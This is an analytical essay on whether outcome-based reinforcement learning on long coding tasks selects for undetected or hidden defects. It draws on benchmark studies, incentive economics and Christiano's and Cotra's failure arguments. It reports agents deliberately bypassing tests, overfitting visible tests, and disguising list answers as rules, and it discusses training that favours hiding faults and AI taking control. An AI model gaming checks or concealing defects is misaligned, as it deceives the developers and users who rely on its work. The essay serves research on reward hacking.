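# Does outcome-based training on long tasks select for undetected defects?

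## The argument, step by step, with a worked example

In reinforcement learning, a developer has an AI system attempt tasks many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the system to make whatever it did in the high-scoring ones more likely. Outcome-based training is a form of reinforcement learning in which the score, or reward, depends on the finished result and not on how the system carried out each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the simplest outcome reward as 1 if a verifier judges the final answer correct and 0 if it does not. A process reward scores the intermediate steps instead. Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a verifier exists, which helps explain why they are common in mathematics and coding. Their known weakness is that a single final score does not show which step earned it.

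For example, a developer might give a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands on its own, the specification of a large program such as a database and leave it to work for some hours. A test suite then runs. If every test passes, the attempt earns a reward of 1, and training makes everything the agent did somewhat more likely, including the sensible design, the careful error handling, and the routine it left half finished because no test called it. If any test fails, the attempt earns nothing, however good the rest of the program was.

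The half-finished routine is an undetected defect, meaning a fault that the check missed when the work was rewarded. The check is whatever decides the reward, such as a test suite, a human reviewer, a grading model or a user's reaction. Coverage is the share of the work that the check examines, and work is sound if it does what the developer asked, including in the parts no check examines. The worry is that coverage shrinks as tasks grow, so training comes to favour work that passes the check over work that is sound. This would happen through selection, because rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent from one round of training to the next, whether or not the system intends anything. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early comparison of the two, recommended outcome-based feedback where "a reliable and complete evaluation metric" exists and process-based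 feedback elsewhere, and a complete metric is hardest to achieve on long tasks.

### The premises

The argument, which has an ancestor in Paul Christiano's essay on goals that people cannot easily measure, rests on five premises:

1. The reward depends only on what the check examines.
2. Coverage falls as tasks lengthen.
3. Some unsound work passes the check.
4. Unsound work that passes is cheaper or easier to produce than sound work.
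5. Nothing later corrects the reward.

The reward depends only on the check almost by definition, and this holds in practice. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), an account of how Alibaba's model developers reward their coding agents, describes test-based rewards as depending only on the final state of the code. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 projects that would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours, also scores only the final state, not the commands and reasoning that led to it.

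The premise that test coverage falls as projects get longer is empirical. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming projects in which agents work against a visible test suite. The short projects average 5,100 lines of code in their reference solutions and 53 visible tests, the medium ones 13,800 lines and 66 tests, and the long ones 45,600 lines and 54 tests. Tests per thousand lines therefore drop from about ten to a little over one. Test counts are a crude measure of coverage, since a single test can run much of a large program's code. The drop is also not inevitable, because tests are easy to produce when a finished program already exists. One SWE-Marathon project, a Rust version of a tool for Java programmers, has 68,186 tests that compare its behaviour with the original's. The premise is safest for new work with no such original.

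Some evidence suggests that unsound work can pass tests. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had people review 15 code contributions by an agent. Those that passed every human-written test still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average before a maintainer could accept them, and none needed less than 15 minutes. The original maintainers had spent 1.3 hours on average doing the same jobs themselves. In SWE-Marathon, by contrast, Desai and colleagues found 132 submissions in 1,300 attempts that contained a deliberate bypass of the tests, and all 132 scored zero. Good defences can evidently stop the blatant cases. But the audit could only find bypasses that left a trace, and Desai and colleagues say it would miss subtle overfitting to the visible tests.

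The premise that sound work uses more of the budget than unsound work is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. In SWE-Marathon, attempted exploits used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) as honest attempts at the same project. Of 526 failures that Desai and colleagues could attribute to the agent, 31.4% were timeouts, so running out of budget is a common way to get no reward. These figures fit the premise but don't establish it, because an exploit is a special kind of unsound work, and some of the agents that timed out were repeating the same steps rather than taking too much care.

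Critics most directly attack the last premise, that nothing later corrects the reward. They point out that defects surface in use and that a developer can then train against them, as Cursor might with Composer, a coding model trained on its users' reactions. The support for the premise is a mathematical result about where a correction can come from. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, when a model is trained against a fixed, imperfect verifier, the complete training record, with every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, is identical whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that reads only this record can tell the two cases apart. More data from the same verifier does not help, so any correction has to use information from outside it.

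### Three versions of the conclusion

People who accept the argument do not always accept the same conclusion, and much of the disagreement goes away once the versions are apart.

The weak version of the argument is that training fails to remove defects the check misses. It requires only that the reward depends on the check, that some unsound work passes, and that nothing later corrects the reward. It does not require any assumption about effort. The conclusion matters more as the check covers less of the work, because training then fails to remove more kinds of defects.

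The middle version holds that training makes those defects more common. If the check treats sound and unsound work alike, unsound work usually needs some other advantage for this to happen. The cost premise supplies one, because unsound attempts earn more reward per try if thorough attempts sometimes run out of time or if the system finds the sloppy route more easily.

According to the strong version, training favours work that hides its defects. This requires everything the middle version does, plus a condition that is not on the list. Hiding a defect must raise the chance of passing, and the system must already produce hidden defects sometimes, because selection can only make existing behaviour more common.

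*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the weak version can hold while the middle one fails. Zhang trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on 250 short Python exercises. One set of runs was rewarded for passing the exercises' original tests, about three for each, and the other for passing a replacement suite of about a hundred. Everything else was the same. Under the original tests, 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training failed the larger suite, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, which is too small a difference to count as a trend. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and judged 48% of them to be wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests. The original tests therefore kept rewarding bugs for 400 steps without making them more common. On new exercises, the two sets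 of runs ended 0.2 percentage points apart.

Zhang's explanation is that a right program and a wrong one that both pass earn the same reward, so training favors neither. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. This is decent evidence against the view that leaky tests must make things worse, but it comes from small models, short tasks and brief training. In an exercise of a few lines, writing a right program takes hardly more work than writing a wrong one that passes.

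Evidence for the strong version is harder to find. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle in which each train has a direction and a set of cars, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The check tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for each listed train, so some models passed by naming the eastbound trains one by one. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule but picked out individual cars by their labels. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign of pressure to conceal, but it is a weak sign because an open list passes the same check, so GPT-5 gained nothing there by disguising its answer. They also could examine GPT-5 only from outside, without knowing what checks had shaped it.

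None of the three versions requires an intent to deceive. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an older example in which a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead. The designers had rewarded something other than what they wanted, and training found the easier way to earn the reward. Even hidden defects could spread this way, if attempts that happened to hide them passed more often.

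### One hundred parts

A small calculation shows what each premise contributes. Suppose an agent can do a 100-part job hastily, which leaves 5 parts defective, or carefully, which leaves none. A checker inspects a random sample of the parts and finds any defect in the parts it inspects. If it finds even one defect, the agent gets no reward.

With two parts inspected, hasty work passes if both are among the 95 good ones. The probability of that is 95/100 × 94/99, or about 90%. Each further inspection multiplies this by another fraction of the same kind. The pass rate is about 58% with 10 parts inspected and about 2.8% with 50.

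If careful work always passes, hasty work never does better, whatever the level of inspection coverage. Thin inspection weakens the pressure towards soundness but does not reverse it, so a system trained this way would still drift towards care, though slowly. This is at most the weak version of the claim, because defects persist but become fewer.

Now suppose careful work fails 20% of the time because it overruns its budget. Its pass rate is then 80% no matter how many parts the check inspects. Hasty work passes more often than that if the check inspects four parts or fewer (81% at four), but less often if it inspects five or more (77% at five). So hasty work has the higher pass rate only when careful work sometimes overruns and the check also inspects few parts.

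Training compounds the difference in pass rates. Suppose hasty work makes up 10% of attempts at the start, and each round reweights hasty and careful work in proportion to their pass rates. With two parts inspected, each round multiplies the odds of hasty against careful work by 0.902/0.80, or about 1.13. Over 20 rounds, the odds grow by a factor of about 11, from 1:9 to 11:9, so hasty work makes up about 55% of attempts.

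| Parts inspected at random | Hasty work passes | Hasty share after 20 rounds if careful work always passes | Hasty share after 20 rounds if careful work passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 58% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 77% | under 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 81% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.4% | 55% |

The number of defects also matters. If hasty work leaves one bad part instead of five, it passes 81% of the time even when the check inspects 19 parts. Hasty work with few defects can therefore outscore careful work at a level of coverage where it would not if it had many.

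The example also shows a weakness in the usual form of the argument. Falling coverage by itself has less effect than the second premise suggests. If the job grows to 1,000 parts and the check still inspects ten, coverage falls from 10% to 1%. But if hasty work leaves defects at the old rate, there are now 50 of them, and the work passes about 60% of the time, up only slightly from 58%. With random inspection and a constant defect rate, the chance of passing depends on the number of parts inspected and barely on the share they make up. Length helps hasty work only if something else changes with it. Defects might become rarer relative to the whole, and with five in 1,000 parts, hasty work passes 95% of the time. Or careful work might overrun more often on long jobs, which seems likely enough.

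The example so far assumes that inspection always reveals a defect. Suppose instead that the defects in hasty work are disguised, so that an inspector who opens a bad part notices the fault only one time in four. With ten parts inspected, disguise raises the pass rate of hasty work from 58% to 88%, which puts it above careful work's 80%. With only two parts inspected, disguise adds just seven points, since hasty work mostly passes anyway. So the strong version does not follow from thin coverage. Disguise raises the pass rate most when the inspector checks a fair amount of the work and is easy to fool.

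Real training does not obey the neat rule of growth in proportion to pass rates. Moya and colleagues derive a condition that is closer to how a language model learns, though it still idealises training as perfectly smooth. Let g be the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct responses more likely, h the same for wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and n the same for responses it rejects. Let q be the share of wrong responses among the accepted ones. That share grows exactly when

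(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

The first term measures whether the changes that favour correct over rejected responses also favour accepted errors over correct ones. It can be negative, in which case learning the task works against the errors. The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows with q, so the more errors the model already produces, the more the reward reinforces them. This is a second way the middle version can hold, even when an accepted error gets the same reward as a correct answer.

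It also means that the result depends on how common errors are among accepted responses at the start. Moya and colleagues simulated a toy model that chooses among a fixed set of responses, with errors initially making up 10%, 30% or 50% of those accepted. When errors started at 10%, reward and correctness rose together. When they started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell. When they started at 50%, correctness fell throughout while reward kept rising.

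### Random and predictable checks

Now suppose the check always inspects the same ten parts instead of picking parts at random. A policy that does those ten well and neglects the other ninety passes every time. Careful work passes only 80% of the time because of its overruns, so training favors the narrow policy. If the narrow policy starts at 10% of attempts, it reaches about 91% after 20 rounds. Without overruns, the two would pass equally often, and training would not favor the complete job.

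If two of the hundred parts are instead inspected at random, the narrow policy passes less than 1% of the time, because both would have to be among the ten good ones. Two random inspections therefore deter wholesale neglect better than ten predictable ones, even though they cover 2% of the parts rather than 10%. However, they miss a handful of scattered defects 90% of the time. Whether a training set-up favours unsound work thus depends on how much extra effort sound work takes and how predictable the check is, as well as how much of the work it examines.

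Moya and colleagues tested a predictable check on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace digits according to a table and give a twelve-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten were not, so copying the hint earned full reward. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. The researchers had made the shortcut easy to find by putting the hint in the prompts and first training the model on examples of copying it. The experiment therefore shows how fast selection works once a system has found a gap in the check, but gives little evidence about how readily a system finds one unaided.

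Helff and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on their train puzzles. They trained two copies of the same model on the same puzzle with the same number of examples, and changed only the check. The ordinary check kept the train names used in the puzzle. The other check renamed every train and car before applying the model's answer, so that a real rule still worked but a list of names did not. Under the ordinary check, a gap opened midway through training between how often answers passed it and how often they survived renaming, and it kept widening. Under the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

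Predictable checks are sometimes better than unpredictable ones, however. Lazear's *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004) shows when, using the example of police on a road. The road has Z miles, and G officers each watch one mile. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver, and the fine is K. If the officers' positions are secret, the expected fine on any mile is KG/Z, and drivers obey everywhere if that exceeds V and nowhere if it is less than V. If the positions are public, drivers slow down on the G watched miles and speed on the rest. Suppose the road is 100 miles long and the fine is 20 times the value of speeding for one mile. With ten hidden officers, the expected fine is twice the gain from speeding, so nobody speeds. With two hidden officers, it is 0.4 times the gain, so everybody speeds on every mile, and announcing the officers' positions would make drivers slow down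 on two of those miles. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), applies the same reasoning to school exams and recommends announcing the exact requirements to pupils who find learning difficult.

Hidden inspections deter neglect only if the expected penalty is large enough. In the 100-part job, one bad part forfeits the whole reward, so even two hidden inspections are enough to stop wholesale neglect. Many training schemes instead reward the fraction of tests passed, so each neglected part loses only its own small share of the reward, as with each mile in Lazear's example. Under such a scheme, a developer who can run only a few inspections may do better to announce that they will cover the most important parts and accept that the others will suffer.

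Random checks can also work when they cover a sample of whole attempts rather than parts of each one. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted answers in full and used the results to steer training away from errors. Final correctness was 95.2%, against 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and the number of audits per run dropped from about 293 to 72. But each audit took very little work, because it only had to settle whether twelve digits were right. On a project of 45,000 lines, fully auditing a single attempt may take more work than the attempt itself.

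## Measurable and unmeasurable goals: Holmström and Milgrom, Christiano and their critics

Employers have a similar problem with people, because they often pay for work they can only partly observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) works out when strong incentives make the problem worse. One of its main examples is a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents thought teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills in the tests, and that a fixed salary would be better. The usual economic models could not represent the opponents' argument, because they included only one kind of effort for each worker.

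### Duties that compete for effort

In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which the tests cover, and effort t₂ into higher-order thinking, which they do not. The school gains B(t₁, t₂), and the teacher bears a cost C(t₁, t₂). The school observes only a noisy test result, x = t₁ + ε, and pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of x.

The result depends mainly on C₁₂, which measures how much an extra unit of effort on one duty raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the duties compete for the teacher's time and energy. If it is negative, work on one makes the other easier.

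Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers do some of both without a bonus, since people can enjoy work up to a point. A bonus makes the teacher put more into basic skills, until the cost of another unit equals α. Higher-order thinking earns no bonus, so the teacher stops as soon as another unit of it would be a burden. If the duties compete, extra drilling brings that point forward. Each additional unit of t₁ displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of t₂, where C₂₂ measures how quickly the marginal cost of teaching higher-order thinking rises. The best bonus is therefore

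α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

Here B₁ and B₂ are the school's gains from one more unit of each kind of effort. The numerator is the gain from another unit of drilling minus the loss from the teaching it displaces. The denominator makes the bonus smaller when test results are noisier (σ² is the variance of the noise) or the teacher is more averse to risk (r measures how much).

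Suppose that every extra hour of drilling displaces half an hour of higher-order teaching. If the school values an hour of each equally, the displaced teaching cancels half the gain, and the best bonus is half what it would be if the duties did not compete (leaving risk aside). If the school values higher-order teaching three times as much, each extra hour of drilling adds 1 unit of value and displaces teaching worth 1.5, so the school should pay no bonus. A more accurate test of basic skills would not change this, because it still would not measure higher-order teaching.

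In the extreme case, the builder cares only about the total hours worked, not how they are divided between tasks. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. On a fixed fee, the builder is willing to work a certain number of hours and divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends no time on detail. Holmström and Milgrom prove that the fixed fee is best here even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

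They also point to patterns in real firms that fit the model. In fast food, franchise owners keep at least 90% of extra sales, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus based on sales or profit. They argue that companies don't pay these bonuses because managers might raise sales in ways that reduce the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. This evidence is only suggestive, because they were interpreting other people's findings and some of the patterns have other explanations.

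Some of this carries over to training. The 100-part example, where careful work sometimes overran its budget, involves competing duties. Tokens an agent spends on untested parts are not available for tested ones. But a fixed wage has no exact equivalent, because a model that gets the same reward for every attempt learns nothing from them, whereas a builder on a fixed fee still builds. The closest equivalent is weaker training pressure, such as fewer rounds or a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour.

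It is also unclear whether C₁₂ is positive in programming. A good design often makes tests easier to pass, in which case rewarding test results also encourages good design. Longer tasks could lower or raise C₁₂, because they give a good design more time to make later work easier but also contain more untested parts that take effort and help with nothing else. The model therefore gives stronger grounds for expecting neglect of parts that are separate from anything the tests run, such as handling for rare errors, than for expecting bad work in general.

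Holmström and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides weaker incentives. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak incentives. They warn that this is not always possible, because speed and quality are often aspects of the same task. An employer can also restrict what workers may do. In their model, the employer should impose more restrictions when performance is harder to measure, which they suggest explains the rigid rules of bureaucracies. The equivalent in training would be to block an agent from editing the tests rather than rely on the reward to discourage it.

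### A theorem on incomplete objectives

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this kind of economics to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They argued that mistakes in a reward function are a fundamental problem, like the gaps in any contract, and not merely the result of poor engineering. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved how bad the result can get when an objective leaves something out, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

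In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A robot receives a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all keep rising together. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps increasing the proxy until the proxy reaches its maximum, or forever if it has no maximum.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and that nothing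 can fall below zero. If it shifts resources evenly, the totals change as follows.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As the proxy rises, total value first rises and then falls. The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot eventually pushes total value below any chosen level if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy that always rises with the attributes it includes.

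The theorem also requires that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any given value, the set of feasible states with at least that total value must be closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns usually ensure this. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all those that are still acceptable. Lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy raises the score. The highest scores must therefore lie outside the acceptable states, and a robot that keeps improving its score ends up in an unacceptable one.

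These assumptions only partly fit outcome-based training. The most important mismatch is that the theorem assumes a proxy that always rewards more of what it measures, whereas a test suite's reward stops rising once every test passes. After that, the agent gains nothing by taking more resources from the untested parts. This agrees with Zhang's finding that bugs persisted but did not spread in short exercises. The theorem is a better guide to tasks so hard that the agent rarely passes every test, or to scores with no ceiling, such as a program's speed. Real training also stops long before the limit the theorem describes.

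Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes would prevent the harm. The first is to have the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, though they admit that a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to protect. The second is to let the person update the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most at that point. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react.

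The second remedy resembles the reply that developers can find defects and train against them. But the person in the model sees the whole state of the world before each update, and a developer who could see the whole state of a program would have no undetected defects. So the result supports later correction only as far as somebody can detect what has gone wrong.

### Trial and error

Holmström and Milgrom's teacher has a limited amount of effort to divide. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is concerned instead with the power of search. Part I of his *What failure looks like* (2019), "You get what you measure", bears on long tasks.

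Christiano compares persuading a voter called Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether voting for her would lead to the kind of society he wants. One can persuade Bob by trying many approaches and keeping whatever works. Trial and error is not enough to help him decide, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. One has to understand what one is doing and why it should turn out well.

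He lists several pairs of goals that differ in this way. One pair is reducing reported crime and preventing crime. A police force can see within weeks whether reports have fallen, but reports also fall if victims find it harder to file them. Another pair is persuading someone and helping them find out what is true. Agreement is easy to observe, but a persuasive falsehood produces it as well as a good argument does.

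People and institutions already favour goals that they can measure. Christiano argues that machine learning will strengthen this bias, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the successful ones without anyone understanding why they succeed. He expects people to keep pursuing what they really want by giving AI proxies for it, such as profit for companies or complaints and reported safety for the police. The proxies will work for some time, but eventually improving them will stop serving the goals behind them.

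Christiano expects people to recognise the problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses, and he expects this to work "for a while". But as the system grows more complex, he argues, fixing the proxies becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people use trial and error for that too. They then need a measure of whether a fix has worked, and that measure has the same weakness as the original proxy. The argument about long tasks does not depend on Part II of the essay, which concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake.

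Christiano returned to the idea in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in 2021. "Outer alignment" means giving a system an objective that captures what people want, as opposed to making sure the system adopts it. In the story, people respond fairly well, using AI to build better rewards and more ways of measuring what is happening, which makes them harder to fool. But AI does a growing share of the work, and the extra measurement eventually falls behind. People then cannot tell a world that is going well from one that only looks that way on every sensor. Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. The story makes alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put it at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each.

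Ajeya Cotra made a more specific argument about training in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagines developers training one powerful neural network on many difficult tasks, such as software development, novel-writing and forecasting, with human feedback as the main source of reward. Human evaluators make mistakes, so honest work will sometimes score lower than work that suits their errors. Training then favours a system that works out what will score well over one that does what people intended. This resembles the strong version of the argument about long tasks, since hiding a fault can raise the score. Cotra concludes that such training would probably lead to AI taking control from people. That conclusion also depends on the system understanding its situation well and pursuing goals of its own outside training, so a reader can accept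 the point about evaluators' mistakes without accepting the rest.

### Objections and replies

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019), by the pseudonymous Grue_Slinky, makes three objections to Part I and says that none is decisive.

The first comes from history. Grue_Slinky argues that people try a new method on everything, soon notice where it fails and stop using it there. People did not forget about love or justice when computers arrived, even though computers could not calculate them. George Dantzig, who in the 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way of finding the best solution to a large class of problems, later used it to plan his own diet. The result included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. A few attempts later, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

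A commenter replied that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, so he could experiment with almost no risk because he could reject an absurd list. A system that acts by itself can do damage before anyone understands what it is doing, and its mistakes may be less obvious than a list that includes a bath of vinegar. Another commenter thought that Part I applies only once AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it, a situation with no real historical precedent.

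Grue_Slinky also objected that companies had deployed a lot of machine learning by the end of 2019, yet there was little sign of the problem. Commenters offered biased classifiers and social media feeds as early signs. They argued that feed algorithms that maximise clicks may push users towards more extreme and predictable tastes, but the evidence for this was disputed even then. A biased classifier might have learned its bias from the data rather than through trial and error.

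The remaining objection is that measurability may not deserve special attention. Machine learning in 2019 was also weak at learning from scarce data and at working out causes, and one could imagine each weakness leading to disaster. The main reply was that further progress would probably remove those weaknesses, while the failure to do what people mean rather than what they measure seemed the most likely to remain. Progress in general ability since then supports this reply. It is harder to judge whether today's systems do what people mean, partly because that requires a good measure.

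A further gap in the essay is why people would not simply reverse course. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, proposed five reasons why they might fail to:

- Organisations that refuse to use the proxies lose ground to those that use them.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against regulation.
- It is genuinely unclear whether things are going badly, since every available measure is improving.
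- Society comes to depend on the systems, and people lose the skills to replace them.
- The systems themselves resist correction, either by making everything look fine or by acting against attempts to change them.

Clarke supports these mechanisms with historical cases, including climate change, the spread of farming and the colonisation of New Zealand. The cases show that such mechanisms exist, but Clarke accepts that they give little evidence of how likely the mechanisms are with AI.

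A case closer to Christiano's own example is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that influences officers' promotion and pay. According to Clarke, one year's figures for New York showed an 80% fall in reported crime, while officers said in interviews that crime had really fallen by only about 40%. Clarke thinks the pressure on the figures may have made cities less safe, but this is hard to know because other policies changed at the same time. Clarke's other example, the pressure on academics to publish, distorts research but may still do more good than harm, since a flawed proxy can be better than the available alternatives.

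People eventually caught the manipulation of CompStat, but Clarke suggested that similar manipulation might be harder to catch in a machine learning system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on Clarke's post, arguing that researchers can inspect a neural network more easily than a human brain. Another commenter, Ofer, replied that one can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but that it is harder to find out why an algorithm put a story in a Facebook feed. Clarke and Shah largely agreed that how hard manipulation is to catch depends on whether AI replaces individual people or whole institutions.

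Two commenters on Christiano's essay raised more general doubts. Tobias Baumann argued that people also chase what is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of trying things and doing more of what works. He attributed the bias towards measurable goals to this method and agreed that the bias is not a necessary feature of AI. Shah expected the problem in Part I to be solved by default, because people could use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning.

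Donald Hobson, another commenter, imagined an AI told to reduce crime that makes the crime report form longer, so that fewer people fill it in. People quickly see what it is doing and correct it. Hobson found this reassuring, because the system would need many such failures before it found a method that nobody noticed. But repeated corrections may also select for tricks that are hard to see, since each correction removes only a trick that people noticed. The result depends on whether the system finds it easier to prevent crime or to invent a subtler trick.

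### Which objections apply to long tasks

The claim about long tasks is much narrower than Christiano's. It does not assume that AI runs the economy or that society loses control of its future. Clarke's five mechanisms therefore matter less, since a developer who discovers that a test suite rewards bad work can change the suite next week. Three of the mechanisms could still delay that change on a smaller scale: competitors may release sooner, test scores may keep rising while quality falls, and programmers who no longer read the code may lose the ability to judge it.

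Grue_Slinky's objection from history is strong here, because software developers routinely notice and correct failures. But Dantzig's whole diet could be checked at a glance, and he saw the vinegar as soon as he read the list. In a large program, nobody may see the fault until an unusual input triggers it, and by then the developer may have trained the next model on the same check. The history of the simplex algorithm shows that people correct faults they can see, but how long faults in large programs stay hidden is still an empirical question.

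The objection about missing evidence is a stronger test of the narrower claim than of Christiano's. In 2019, Christiano's defenders could answer that AI did not yet have enough influence for the problem to show. That answer no longer works, because agents now do long programming tasks. If the middle version is right, then after training against a thin check, work that passes the check should fail held-out tests (tests the system never sees) more often than before, and the increase should be larger on longer tasks. If researchers looked carefully and found no such trend, this would count heavily against the claim.

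The question of why to single out measurability has little bearing on the narrower claim, which does not say that measurement is AI's most important weakness. But the claim does face a related problem, because long programs can contain defects for reasons unrelated to selection, such as the agent lacking skill or losing track of earlier decisions. Finding more hidden faults in long work is therefore not enough to show that training selects for them. That requires comparing the same system before and after training, or under two different checks.

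Baumann is right that intelligent systems could pursue hard-to-measure goals, but an agent that can write sound error handling may still learn to skip it if skipping it saves effort and doesn't lower its reward. Shah's hope that AI will help people reason is more relevant, since a second model can check far more code than a human reviewer can. If that model does the grading, however, the developer still needs some way to find out what it misses.

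The claim about long tasks also differs from Christiano's in the kind of goal involved. Many of his examples are hard to measure by nature, such as whether someone is living a good life, which no test can settle. A defect in a program can often be measured in principle, but nobody has done so. For example, one more test would show whether a database recovers properly when the disk is full. But there are thousands of such tests to write, and somebody has to think of the right one and pay to run it.

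The problem with long tasks is more tractable than Christiano's because a software developer can choose to measure more, whereas the school in Holmström and Milgrom's model has no way to measure higher-order thinking. Random inspection can also deter neglect of error handling, since an inspector who reads the routine can tell whether it works. It doesn't help with goals where the inspector wouldn't recognise good work even after looking at it.

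Some qualities of software resemble Christiano's harder goals. When the developer gives the reward, there may be no way to measure whether a design will be easy to change in two years or suits needs that its users have not yet discovered. More tests would not help much. The developer could wait two years before giving the reward, but that is a long delay, and by then other people's changes would also have affected the result.

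## SpecBench and the METR maintainer study: work that passes its tests and is still unsound

To find out what a test suite misses, Zhao and colleagues wrote a second suite for each of the 30 projects in SpecBench and kept it from the agent. The projects range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a written specification, some starter code and the visible tests, which it can run repeatedly while it works. The researchers then run the held-out tests on what it produced.

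Each visible test exercises one feature, and each held-out test combines several. In the database project, the visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables, group the results and filter the groups. A held-out test might join a table of employees to a table of departments, group the result by a column that came from the join, and keep only some of the groups. The specification requires the program to handle such combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both suites. The gap for a program is

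Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its joining and grouping routines each worked on their own, but they had no shared record of the tables, so the grouping routine could not find columns that the join had added.

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool they paired with several other models. The models all date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better. In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, for example, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points between the two.

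The gaps were larger on larger projects. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on projects over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, and forty form 780. If a developer writes one test per feature, the number of tests grows by a factor of four while the number of pairs grows by a factor of about 17. In the example of the 100-part job, a longer job helped hasty work only if something else changed with length. That happens here because more of the possible faults in a longer job lie in interactions between features, which single-feature tests don't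 check.

But the trend is loose, with code size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues call it a coarse stand-in for difficulty, since some small projects have awkward interactions and some large ones divide neatly into parts. The large projects also differ in kind, as most are programs such as compilers, databases and emulators. Some of the test suites are small. The database project has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points. A program that fails every test also has a gap of zero, so a small gap is a good sign only when the visible score is high.

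### Inability or neglect

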